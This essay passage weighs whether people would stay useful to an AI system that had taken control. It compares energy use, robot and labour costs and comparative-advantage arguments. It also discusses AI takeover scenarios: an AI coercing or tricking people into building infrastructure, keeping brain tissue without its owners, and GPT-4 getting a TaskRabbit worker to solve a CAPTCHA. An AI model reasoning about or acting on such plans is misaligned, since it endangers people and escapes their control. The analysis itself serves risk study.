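The comparison so far leaves out training. BLOG@CACM cites an estimate of 1,287,000 kWh for training GPT-3, a 2020 model. A 20 W brain uses about 3,500 kWh in its first 20 years, less than 1/300 as much. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems.

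However, a company can train a model once and run any number of copies, while every person has to learn afresh. Suppose training a present-day model takes 300 million kWh, over 200 times the energy used to train GPT-3. If the model does a billion seven-hour tasks before a newer one replaces it, training adds 0.3 kWh to each task. If it does only ten million, training adds 30 kWh.

A fair comparison also has to include the hours when people aren't working. Someone who spends 20 years growing up and then works 2,080 hours a year for 40 years lives about 526,000 hours in that time and works 83,200 of them. Each hour of work therefore takes 6.3 hours of life, and a seven-hour task takes 44 hours of life.

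| What counts | During the task | With the rest of life, or with training |
|---|---|---|
| Brain alone | 0.14 kWh | 0.9 kWh |
| Whole body | 0.7 kWh | 4.4 kWh |
| Share of US energy use | 64 kWh | about 400 kWh |
| AI agent, if its model does a billion tasks | 0.05–0.5 kWh | 0.35–0.8 kWh |
| AI agent, if its model does ten million tasks | 0.05–0.5 kWh | 30–30.5 kWh |

People can therefore be more energy-efficient than a model that few customers use, if only their bodies' energy use is counted, but they are less efficient than a widely used model in every row. The figures for the brain and the body leave out the energy used to produce food, and those for the AI agent leave out the energy used to make chips. The national figure does cover farming and food processing, but it describes how Americans live now, which takes far more energy than a person needs to subsist.

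A system deciding whether to keep adults who are already alive would compare only the energy each option needs from then on. It would ignore the energy already spent on raising them and on its own training, since it couldn't get that back. A working adult lives about 4.2 hours for each hour of work, so at 100 W a seven-hour task takes about 3 kWh, roughly 6 to 60 times what the AI agent uses. The system could narrow the gap by making people work longer hours, but that would hardly count as protecting them.

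### Why an efficient brain can lose

The brain seems to use little energy for each small step, and some people take its low power consumption as a sign that machines will struggle to compete with it. If each of its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, passes on one signal a second, a 20 W brain uses about 0.2 trillionths of a joule per signal. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 W and can do about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, so it uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation. A signal and an arithmetic operation are not equivalent, and the number of signals is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

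The energy needed to finish a task is the energy per step multiplied by the number of steps, which can differ enormously between a person and a machine. A person who multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper in five minutes uses about 6,000 joules in the brain alone. A pocket calculator running on a thousandth of a watt gives the answer within a second, using at most a thousandth of a joule. The person uses more energy because long multiplication keeps a whole brain running for five minutes, however little energy each signal uses.

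The same can happen in office work. In seven hours, the brain passes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ signals by the count above. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Writing 200,000 tokens therefore takes 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, about one-sixtieth of the number of brain signals. At the H100's best rate, that would use about 8 Wh. Real agents use more energy because they also process input and because chips use much of their energy to move data.

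People may well use less energy than AI systems to learn something new from a few examples, since an AI system often needs a great many examples to learn what a child picks up from a handful. People would keep this advantage in jobs that are always new and never need repeating. When a skill is useful in many places, the ability to copy it between AI systems matters more than the energy needed to learn it.

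### Adding a person to an AI

Even if AI systems outperform people, a person and an AI together might outperform the AI alone. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this would last. They write that a chess program with a human partner plays better than a human but worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone.

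The chess claim would have been wrong in 2005. That year, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Former world champion Garry Kasparov described the tournament in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) and wrote that teams of people and machines had dominated even the strongest computers. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, nearly every game now ends in a draw. This suggests that a human partner adds little, but it is weaker evidence that the partner does harm. Harm is more likely in fast games, where a person has no time to check a hunch.

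The medical claim has better support. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on written case descriptions. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts, so the test covered only part of a doctor's job.

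The broadest evidence from that period is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Nearly all the AI systems tested were much weaker than current ones, so the results are out of date as a measure of AI ability.

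Simple arithmetic explains the pattern. Suppose an AI is right in a share a of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes but spoils a share s of its right answers. The team then beats the AI only if

c × (1 − a) > s × a

A human reviewer raises the accuracy of an AI that is right 73% of the time only if the reviewer is more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a right answer. At 90% accuracy the ratio must exceed 9, and at 99% it must exceed 99. A reviewer whose skill stays the same therefore goes from raising accuracy to lowering it as the AI improves.

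People can also contribute without overruling the AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) combined independent diagnoses from doctors and five AI models on more than 2,000 cases. Mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. This is good evidence that human opinions add useful variety. The result would apply to a superintelligence only if people still caught errors that a varied set of AI systems would miss.

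In another newer study, AI took over part of a team's work. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan, but in the trial an AI system sent the riskier scans to two readers and the rest to one. The clinics found 29% more cancers than usual with 44% less reading. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved the result.

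Judging research is one kind of mental work where people still seem to be ahead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested AI models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking them to choose the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would often score five points above or below 50%, so the differences between models mean little. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between the best model and people.

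The test measures agreement with experts, though, and the experts' shared taste could be mistaken. If the experts are right, people have an advantage in work where nobody can quickly check the answer, which is also where developers have the most trouble training AI systems. This is a strong reason for AI companies to keep human researchers for now, but it would not apply to a superintelligence, which by definition judges research far better than people do.

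In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure covers different kinds of help. An engineer who finds a fault that the AI missed is doing something the AI could not do. Telling the AI which feature the company wants is supplying a goal, which a system with its own final goals would not need.

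### Living neurons as computing hardware

People compare best on energy when only the brain is counted, so an AI system might prefer to use brain cells without the rest of the person. Researchers have already built small computers of this kind. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan et al., 2022) describes one made of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons, grown on a grid of electrodes and connected to the video game Pong. The electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a regular signal after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. Within five minutes they kept the ball in play for longer, although they still played poorly.

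In 2025 Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind that experiment, began selling the CL1, a computer that keeps such neurons alive for up to six months. The company said a rack of 30 uses 850 to 1,000 W, or about 30 W each. A whole human brain uses about 20 W and has roughly 100,000 times as many neurons. Nearly all of the CL1's power goes to electronics and life support, which engineers could improve, so this doesn't prove that living hardware has to be inefficient. The brain can run on 20 W because a body feeds, warms and cleans it.

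Suppose engineers overcame this, and neurons turned out to be the best hardware for some kinds of thinking. A system could then grow them from stem cells, in whatever shape and number the task needed, without limbs, sleep or the wish to do something else. One could object that a brain learns to think by growing up in a body among other people, so loose tissue would never be as capable. That is a good reason not to expect much from today's dishes of neurons. But it would be a reason to keep people only if no artificial body or simulated childhood could do the same job, and if brains that had grown up among people were worth the extra energy.

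Until the 1980s, drug companies got insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. The value of these organs was no reason to keep the animals alive, and the organs became less valuable once companies could make insulin in bacteria. Likewise, the efficiency of brain tissue would give an AI system a reason to keep the tissue until something better was available, but no reason to keep the people it came from.

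## Physical work and the period when AI systems need people

Even an AI system that needed nobody's advice would, for now, need people to do physical work. AI runs on chips and electricity, and people mine the quartz and copper, staff the chip factories, build the power stations and replace the parts that fail. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots, discuss when this might end. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. Lee expects machines to need people for decades longer than Cotra does.

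This dependence is the best reason to think that people are an efficient resource. They only have to be better than the machines that exist, not better than every possible machine. Billions of people exist already, and they live in most of the places where there is work to do. Lee points out that if a factory needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to deal with whatever the machines there can't.

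People also know things that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings.

### Keeping what exists or building something new

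Families and schools have already paid to raise and train the people now alive, so an AI system that used them would have to pay only for their subsistence, whereas it would have to build each robot first. For the same reason, keeping an old car is often cheaper than buying a new one, even if no manufacturer would build the old model today.

Replacing the hours of three billion workers would take 1.2 billion robots, if a robot works 20 hours a day and a person works eight. At $30,000 each, the robots would cost $36 trillion, roughly a third of what the world economy produces in a year. Cotra believes manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would need about 17 years to reach a total of 1.2 billion.

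### What an hour of work costs

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that humanoid robots use parts similar to a car's and should cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make them in numbers similar to cars. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000.

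Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works 20 hours a day for five years. It works 36,500 hours in all, so its price comes to $0.82 an hour before power and repairs. Suppose also that a person costs $3 a day to keep and works eight hours every day. An hour of that person's work costs $0.38, less than half as much. The $3, the working hours and the robot's lifespan are only illustrative, so it matters how easily other values would reverse the result. In general, the robot's cost for the amount of work a person does in an hour is

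cost = (P / (7,300 × L) + r) / q

P is the robot's price, L is the number of years it lasts, and 7,300 is the number of hours it works in a year. r is the hourly cost of power and repairs, which the table leaves out, and q is how much the robot gets done in an hour compared with a person.

| Worker | Cost of one person-hour of work |
|---|---|
| Robot: $30,000, lasts five years, as fast as a person | $0.82 |
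| The same robot at $20,000 | $0.55 |
| The same robot at $13,500 | $0.37 |
| The $30,000 robot, if it lasts ten years | $0.41 |
| The $30,000 robot, if it lasts one year | $4.11 |
| The $30,000 robot, if it is half as fast as a person | $1.64 |
| The $30,000 robot, if it lasts ten years and is twice as fast | $0.21 |
| Person: $3 a day, eight hours every day | $0.38 |
| The same person working 2,080 hours a year | $0.53 |
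| The same person, eight hours every day, also supporting someone who doesn't work | $0.75 |

In the first calculation, the robot becomes cheaper than the person once its price falls below about $13,700. Unitree's G1 already costs slightly less than that, but it is the size of a child and can't do most of an adult's work.

Repair costs could easily decide whether a robot or a person is cheaper. If the $30,000 robot draws 500 W at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and needs repairs worth 5% of its price each year, running it adds $0.26 an hour, for a total of $1.08. Lee worries about a robot that has to return to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out. At $500 a visit, repairs alone would add $3.57 an hour. A human body heals small injuries, such as a cut finger, by itself and can work for decades.

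Robots can also gain the advantage of already existing. Once the $30,000 robot has been built, its price is no longer part of the comparison, and using it costs only $0.26 an hour, less than keeping the person. If repairs cost 10% of the price each year, the running cost would be $0.46 an hour and the person would still be cheaper. But people age and die, and raising a replacement for 18 years at $3 a day costs about $19,700. Spread over 40 years of work, that adds $0.17 an hour, and the system has to wait 18 years for the first hour of work.

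Companies have a much stronger reason to build robots than this comparison suggests, because they pay wages. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces people who earn $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. If it replaced people who cost $0.38 an hour to keep, paying for itself would take more than nine years. An AI system that took control of the world while people were still cheaper than new robots might therefore inherit many robots that companies had built to save on wages.

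### What robots can do so far

These calculations assume the robot can do the job. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

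The results varied widely by task. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought to it. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Almost any adult can do both chores without training.

Real robots are harder to control. In one test with real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens, which implies about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. Using the illustrative robot's body for half an hour costs $0.41, so nearly all the expense is in controlling it. For $115, the system could keep the person in the table working for about 300 hours.

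Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, expects this to change quickly. If progress continues at its pace since September, the best system would complete 90% of those tasks within a year, for about $12 each, which would still pay for 32 hours of the person's work. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete only about a quarter of them. The slower projection is at least as believable, because the faster one rests on less than three months of results and much of the recent gain came from two models released within eight days.

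Models built for robots do better on narrower jobs. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new one, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable model of the kind. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, humanoid robots running this model and a second one that kept track of the overall job picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, but the company did not disclose how many attempts there were, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

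A 96% success rate may still leave a lot of work for people. If the rate applies to each part separately, a container of ten parts is entirely correct only about two-thirds of the time, and somebody has to find and fix the errors in the rest. The model was less reliable on household jobs, though it improved greatly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model's success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

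Factories have avoided many of these problems by arranging the work to suit machines. According to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), robots at a FANUC plant near Mount Fuji have assembled other robots around the clock since 2001, without lights, heating or human supervision. The plant still depends on many people elsewhere to produce its metal, chips and electricity.

### AI systems that direct people

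A system could also make better use of the people it already has. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could bring about very fast growth in physical industry. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide this growth into three phases. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. In the second, robots and factories make more robots and factories without human help. In the third, machines build things with atomic precision.

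The first phase would make people more useful. If advice through an earpiece let a person do three times as much in an hour, a robot working at the person's original speed would have to cost less than about $4,600, instead of $13,700, to be the cheaper choice. David Manheim objected that Davidson and Hadshar may have greatly underestimated what directed workers could do. A comment on *The Industrial Explosion* explains that their estimate assumes workers' abilities follow a normal distribution, in which hardly anyone is far above average. If the best workers are many times better than average, and AI advice could bring ordinary workers closer to their level, the gain would be much larger.

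Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version, in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do as it tells them. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people would refuse. He also doubts that a few thousand people would be enough and suggests the AI would need tens of millions. These people would stay alive because they were useful to the AI, but they would have little freedom.

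AI systems can already ask people to do things for them. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. After AI agents began posting in large numbers on Moltbook, a social network made for them, Clark (2026) asked in *Import AI 443* what would happen when agents started offering people money for tasks. An agent that hires people on the open market has to pay wages, so the relevant comparison is Binder's at $30 an hour, which strongly favours a robot wherever a robot can do the job.

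### Machines that make their own replacements

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) says this dependence would end with self-sufficient AI, defined as a population of AI systems, together with the machinery that supports them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the systems would have to maintain their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations.

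Binder has estimated how fast such an economy could grow. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore it takes to make aluminium. Today, investors gain little from building factories they can't staff, so about four-fifths of output goes to consumption. If factories could also produce their own workers, the economy could reinvest almost all of its output. Binder calculates that output would then double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it still went to consumption.

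The calculation uses production methods from 2017 and assumes no new inventions except AI that can do people's mental work at a competitive cost. Binder believes this AI could also operate robots. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that making them ten times more expensive would hardly slow growth. But the tables describe industries that people still run, so they can show how much steel and machinery an automated economy would need, but not whether robots could do every job in it.

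The change would also begin slowly. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because there are few robots today and few machine tools to make them. During that time people might become more valuable. He thinks more people might go to work in factories as investors compete to build automated ones.

Later, robots could far outnumber people. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman estimates that the sunlight reaching the Earth could supply around a million watts per person. That is enough to run 10,000 human-sized robots for every person, if each robot uses about 100 W, as a person does. With that many robots, people would do only about one ten-thousandth of the physical work, even if each person worked as well as a robot. An AI system could therefore have reason to build the robots even if people were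 just as efficient, because eight billion people could not do that much work.

### How long people remain necessary

In January 2026 Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee gives it a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives.

Their disagreement is partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could quickly make existing robots much more useful. The recent results support her to some extent. On Playground, which ranks the software that controls robots, the best program's odds of outscoring an older one rose more than ninefold in three months.

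Lee thinks robot bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Binder replies that people already do skilled work through much cruder devices. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with hooks. He also expects factories to fix tools directly to robot arms, so the robots won't need to grip them. This is convincing for new factories, but less so for repairing a burst pipe in an old building.

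Lee's case is strongest on durability, because better software doesn't make motors last longer. Six years before the conversation, he visited Starship, a company whose small robots delivered lunch at a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suspects that the remaining engineering, maintenance by people and low profits all contributed. He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with simpler machines and hire a person for the rest, because that costs less than a robot that can do everything.

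Binder thinks that a few remaining human tasks would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 could switch to it, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This assumes that they could move to where the work was and learn to do it. After that growth, each worker would support 20 times as much production, so losing one would matter far more to the system. The last few tasks could still keep a system dependent on people for a long time.

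The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more dismissive. Interviewed for The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (September 2025), he said of robots that "we can do pathetically little with them" and joked that people could escape a killer robot by shutting a door. He argued that robots take so long to deploy that people would have time to stop a malevolent AI. The joke is a poor guide to what later robots will be able to do, but his point about deployment agrees with Lee's.

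A superintelligence might not need robots like today's. Cotra thinks it could direct people and machines in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves, avoiding the long wait for robot factories. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI systems would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades. Nobody has built such a device, and how soon one could exist depends mainly on how much a superintelligence could work out without long experiments.

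The Spectator reports that Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first. Cotra draws the same conclusion from her definition, since AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she adds that AI systems might take control of the world while they still needed people for physical work, and could trick or force some people into building whatever was missing.

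Such a system would not need everybody. If keeping AI running takes 50 million people, that is about 0.6% of the world's population. The true number is higher, because other people have to supply those workers with food, medicine and spare parts. A cautious system might also keep many more people because it could not tell who was essential. Cotra wants researchers to work out how many people each part of the AI industry needs and track how that number changes. She thinks that if it fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing people could be enough.

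## Whether trade would make people worth keeping

Even if AI systems outdid people at every job, each side could gain by trading with the other. Hall's example of widgets and doohickeys relies on this result, which David Ricardo published in 1817 and economists call comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than another worker would. Unless one worker beats another by exactly the same factor at everything, each has a comparative advantage in something. People in this debate rarely question the result, but they disagree about whether it applies to a superintelligence and whether humans could live on what they earned.

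### Hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates the result with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

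Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted and works fewer hours, even though Freedonia is faster at making both.

The saving comes from opportunity cost. In the time Freedonia takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns, whereas Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both therefore gain by trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. Yudkowsky's example uses a rate of two.

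The calculation relies on assumptions that usually hold well enough between friendly countries:

1. Both countries go on existing, however little they earn.
2. Each keeps its own property, because the other cannot seize it or would lose too much by trying.
3. Dealing with each other takes little effort. Freedonia saves only one hour in 26, so it would stop trading if haggling, shipping and checking took longer than that.
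4. Neither can turn the other's resources into a better trading partner. If Freedonians took over Sylvania's kitchens and worked at their usual speed, they could make 30 of each item there in 26 hours, where the Sylvanians now work for 45.

All four could fail between people and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky concentrates on the first, writing that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, although it wasn't always profitable to give horses enough hay to live on.

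### What a person has to produce to stay alive

The Sylvanians in the example never have to buy food. Suppose instead that a person needs r units of energy a day to stay alive, and that a machine makes m units of some product from each unit of energy. Whoever lets the person have those r units gives up m × r of the product. The person can therefore pay for subsistence only if

y ≥ m × r

where y is the value of what the person produces in a day, measured in the same product.

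A person can have a comparative advantage and still produce less value than a machine would with the same energy. Suppose a machine can turn one unit of energy into either four tiles or two songs. A person needs ten units a day and can make either ten tiles or 15 songs. The machine gives up two tiles for every song, and the person gives up only two-thirds of a tile, so the person should make songs. If machines also make songs, a song sells for two tiles, and the person earns 30 tiles a day, three times as much as by making tiles. But a machine could make 40 tiles with the ten units of energy the person needs.

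But a machine could make 40 tiles with ten units of energy, so nobody with a machine would sell that energy for less than 40 tiles. The person's 30 tiles buy only 7.5 units, so the person starves even though the wage is well above zero. If machines became twice as efficient at making both tiles and songs, the person would still earn 30 tiles, but those tiles would buy only 3.75 units.

The comparison between a $3-a-day worker and a $30,000 robot left out this effect because it held the cost of supporting a person constant. If the owners of machines bid up land and energy until that cost reached $30 a day, an hour of the person's work would cost $3.75 instead of $0.38. If the robot's electricity also became ten times as expensive, its hourly cost would rise only from $0.82 to $1.27.

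The same condition applies to forced labour. Someone who could make the person work without pay would still gain from feeding them only if y were at least m × r. People who met the condition would be worth keeping alive, but not necessarily worth paying or leaving free.

### If computing power stays scarce

The best-known defence of human work on these grounds is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics writer Noah Smith. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. His example is a human doctor who produces $200 of value in an hour-long appointment. An AI would produce $1,000 in the same appointment, but could use the same computing power to produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total, so the human keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much as the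 AI would in that role.

Engineers often tell Smith that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. He replies that no amount of abundance would be enough, because a society with far more AI would also be far richer and have more valuable things for AI to do. Using AI for its least valuable jobs would still mean giving up something better. He adds that people in such a society might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

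Smith's argument depends on a limit that applies to AI systems but not to people. Computing power is such a limit because human brains don't use any, but energy isn't, because people need it too. Smith concedes that if more energy were all it took to make more computing power, it could make economic sense to starve people. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only said well-paid human work was possible, and he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

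The tiles and songs show how much scarce chips could help. So far the machines themselves have been free. Suppose that running a machine on one unit of energy takes chips worth k tiles. The machine's owner can now pay at most m − k for the energy, so the condition becomes

y ≥ (m − k) × r

With m at 4 and k at 1, ten units of energy cost 30 tiles and the person just survives. If chips become scarcer and k rises to 2, the same energy costs 20 tiles and the person has ten tiles left over. But the more efficient the machines are, the scarcer chips have to be for the person to survive. If a machine made 40 tiles or 20 songs from each unit of energy, the person would survive only if paying for chips used up at least 37 of the 40 tiles.

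Chips could take that much if nobody could make more of them, since plenty of energy would then have no machine to use it. Smith has some evidence that chip factories are a separate bottleneck. The cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, by a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, while energy prices have changed little. But newer factories produce much more computing power, so the cost of a factory is a poor guide to the cost of a calculation.

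An article on Econlib, an economics website, makes a similar case from physics. It reports that the cost of running an AI model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. It argues that transistors can't shrink much further, because today's are spaced about 48 nanometres apart and the smallest possible gate is 0.34 nanometres wide, which leaves room for a 140-fold improvement. But that figure is a ratio of lengths, and transistors cover a surface, so the same shrinkage in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many into the same area. Chips also didn't become anywhere near 280 times denser in those two years, so most of the fall in cost must have come from something else.

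In an economy that people run, Smith's argument is sound as long as chips are scarcer than energy. Chips could stay scarcer for decades, since chip factories are among the hardest things to build, but this is much less likely once AI systems can build them without human help. After that, the limit would have to come from law, and people would have to be able to enforce it.

### Jobs that use valuable materials

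Most work needs inputs other than labour, such as materials. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, points out that an AI system may make a better product from the same materials. The post also mentions that explaining a job to a person could take longer than having an AI do it, and that the jobs left to people might change faster than people could retrain.

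The point about materials is the most damaging, because competition for them can push the value of a person's work below zero. Suppose a tailor makes a coat worth $130 from a piece of cloth, and an AI system makes one worth $180 from the same cloth. If the cloth costs $100, the tailor earns $30. But if cloth is scarce and the AI's time costs $10 a coat, companies will bid the price of the cloth up to $170. The tailor would then lose $40 on every coat, even without taking a wage.

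One reader of the reply defended Smith by arguing that AI systems would be too expensive for ordinary jobs because they would be busy with work like fusion power and curing diseases. In the example, if making a coat kept an AI from work worth $60, companies would bid only $120 for the cloth and the tailor would earn $10. Whether the tailor earns anything therefore depends on how scarce AI time is compared with cloth. The reply's objection applies less to jobs that use few materials, such as teaching or singing, although the people doing them still need food.

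### Work that people want from people

Another defence is that people and AI systems are imperfect substitutes, so more AI would make human work more valuable instead of replacing it. Chess programs have long beaten every human player, yet people still pay to watch humans play. The economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss a broader version in the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), where one candidate for what stays scarce is the "relational sector", meaning work that customers value partly because a person does it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any work a person can.)

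People's preference for services from other people could support a lot of workers. Suppose the world economy grew tenfold, to about $1,100 trillion a year, and people spent 1% of that on such services. Split among three billion workers, that would be about $10 a day each, and it would rise as the customers got richer. That would cover subsistence at $3 a day unless the same growth more than tripled the price of food and land.

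History also seems to support the optimists, since machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1800 and wages have risen enormously. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek replies that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He thinks it created them because production could not grow without more human labour, and that this will change once machines can supply the labour. On his account, wages would probably rise until automation passed some threshold, and then collapse.

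Customers might also care less about being served by a human than they expect. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, imagines an AI therapist that does everything the world's best therapists do, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He doubts that many people would insist on a human, or would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical team because it lacked empathy. His argument is more convincing for medicine than for sport or friendship, where having a person there is much of what people want.

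Customers can buy what they prefer only if they have the money. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of the company Mechanize, accept that full automation could push wages below subsistence, but expect most people to become much better off. They point out that people also have other income, such as returns on investments. In the example of tiles and songs, a person who owned ten units of energy a day wouldn't have to earn anything.

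That defence depends on people owning property, but the claim being tested is that their usefulness would protect them. Human customers want human singers, and a human government may feed people who can't find work. An indifferent AI system that had taken control of the economy would have neither motive. Smith lists this scenario among his worries and notes that his essay assumes humans own the AI and receive its profits.

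### An economy in which computers can do everything

Restrepo turns the question into a model of a whole economy. In it, people or computers can do each kind of work, so the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

L is the human labour and Q the computing power that go into the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. He assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

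He then distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not. He proves that computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

Restrepo explains that computers would do some of every kind of bottleneck work, although comparative advantage might suggest that they would specialize and leave some of it entirely to people. If they did specialize, they would produce more and more of some things while a fixed number of people produced the same amount of the rest. A very large country trading with a small one likewise ends up making both goods, and the price of each good is the amount of the other that the large country gives up to make it. If Freedonia were a thousand times bigger, it would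 have to make most of its own hot dogs, and it would give Sylvania up to 2.25 buns for each additional one, because it gives up 2.25 buns to make a hot dog itself.

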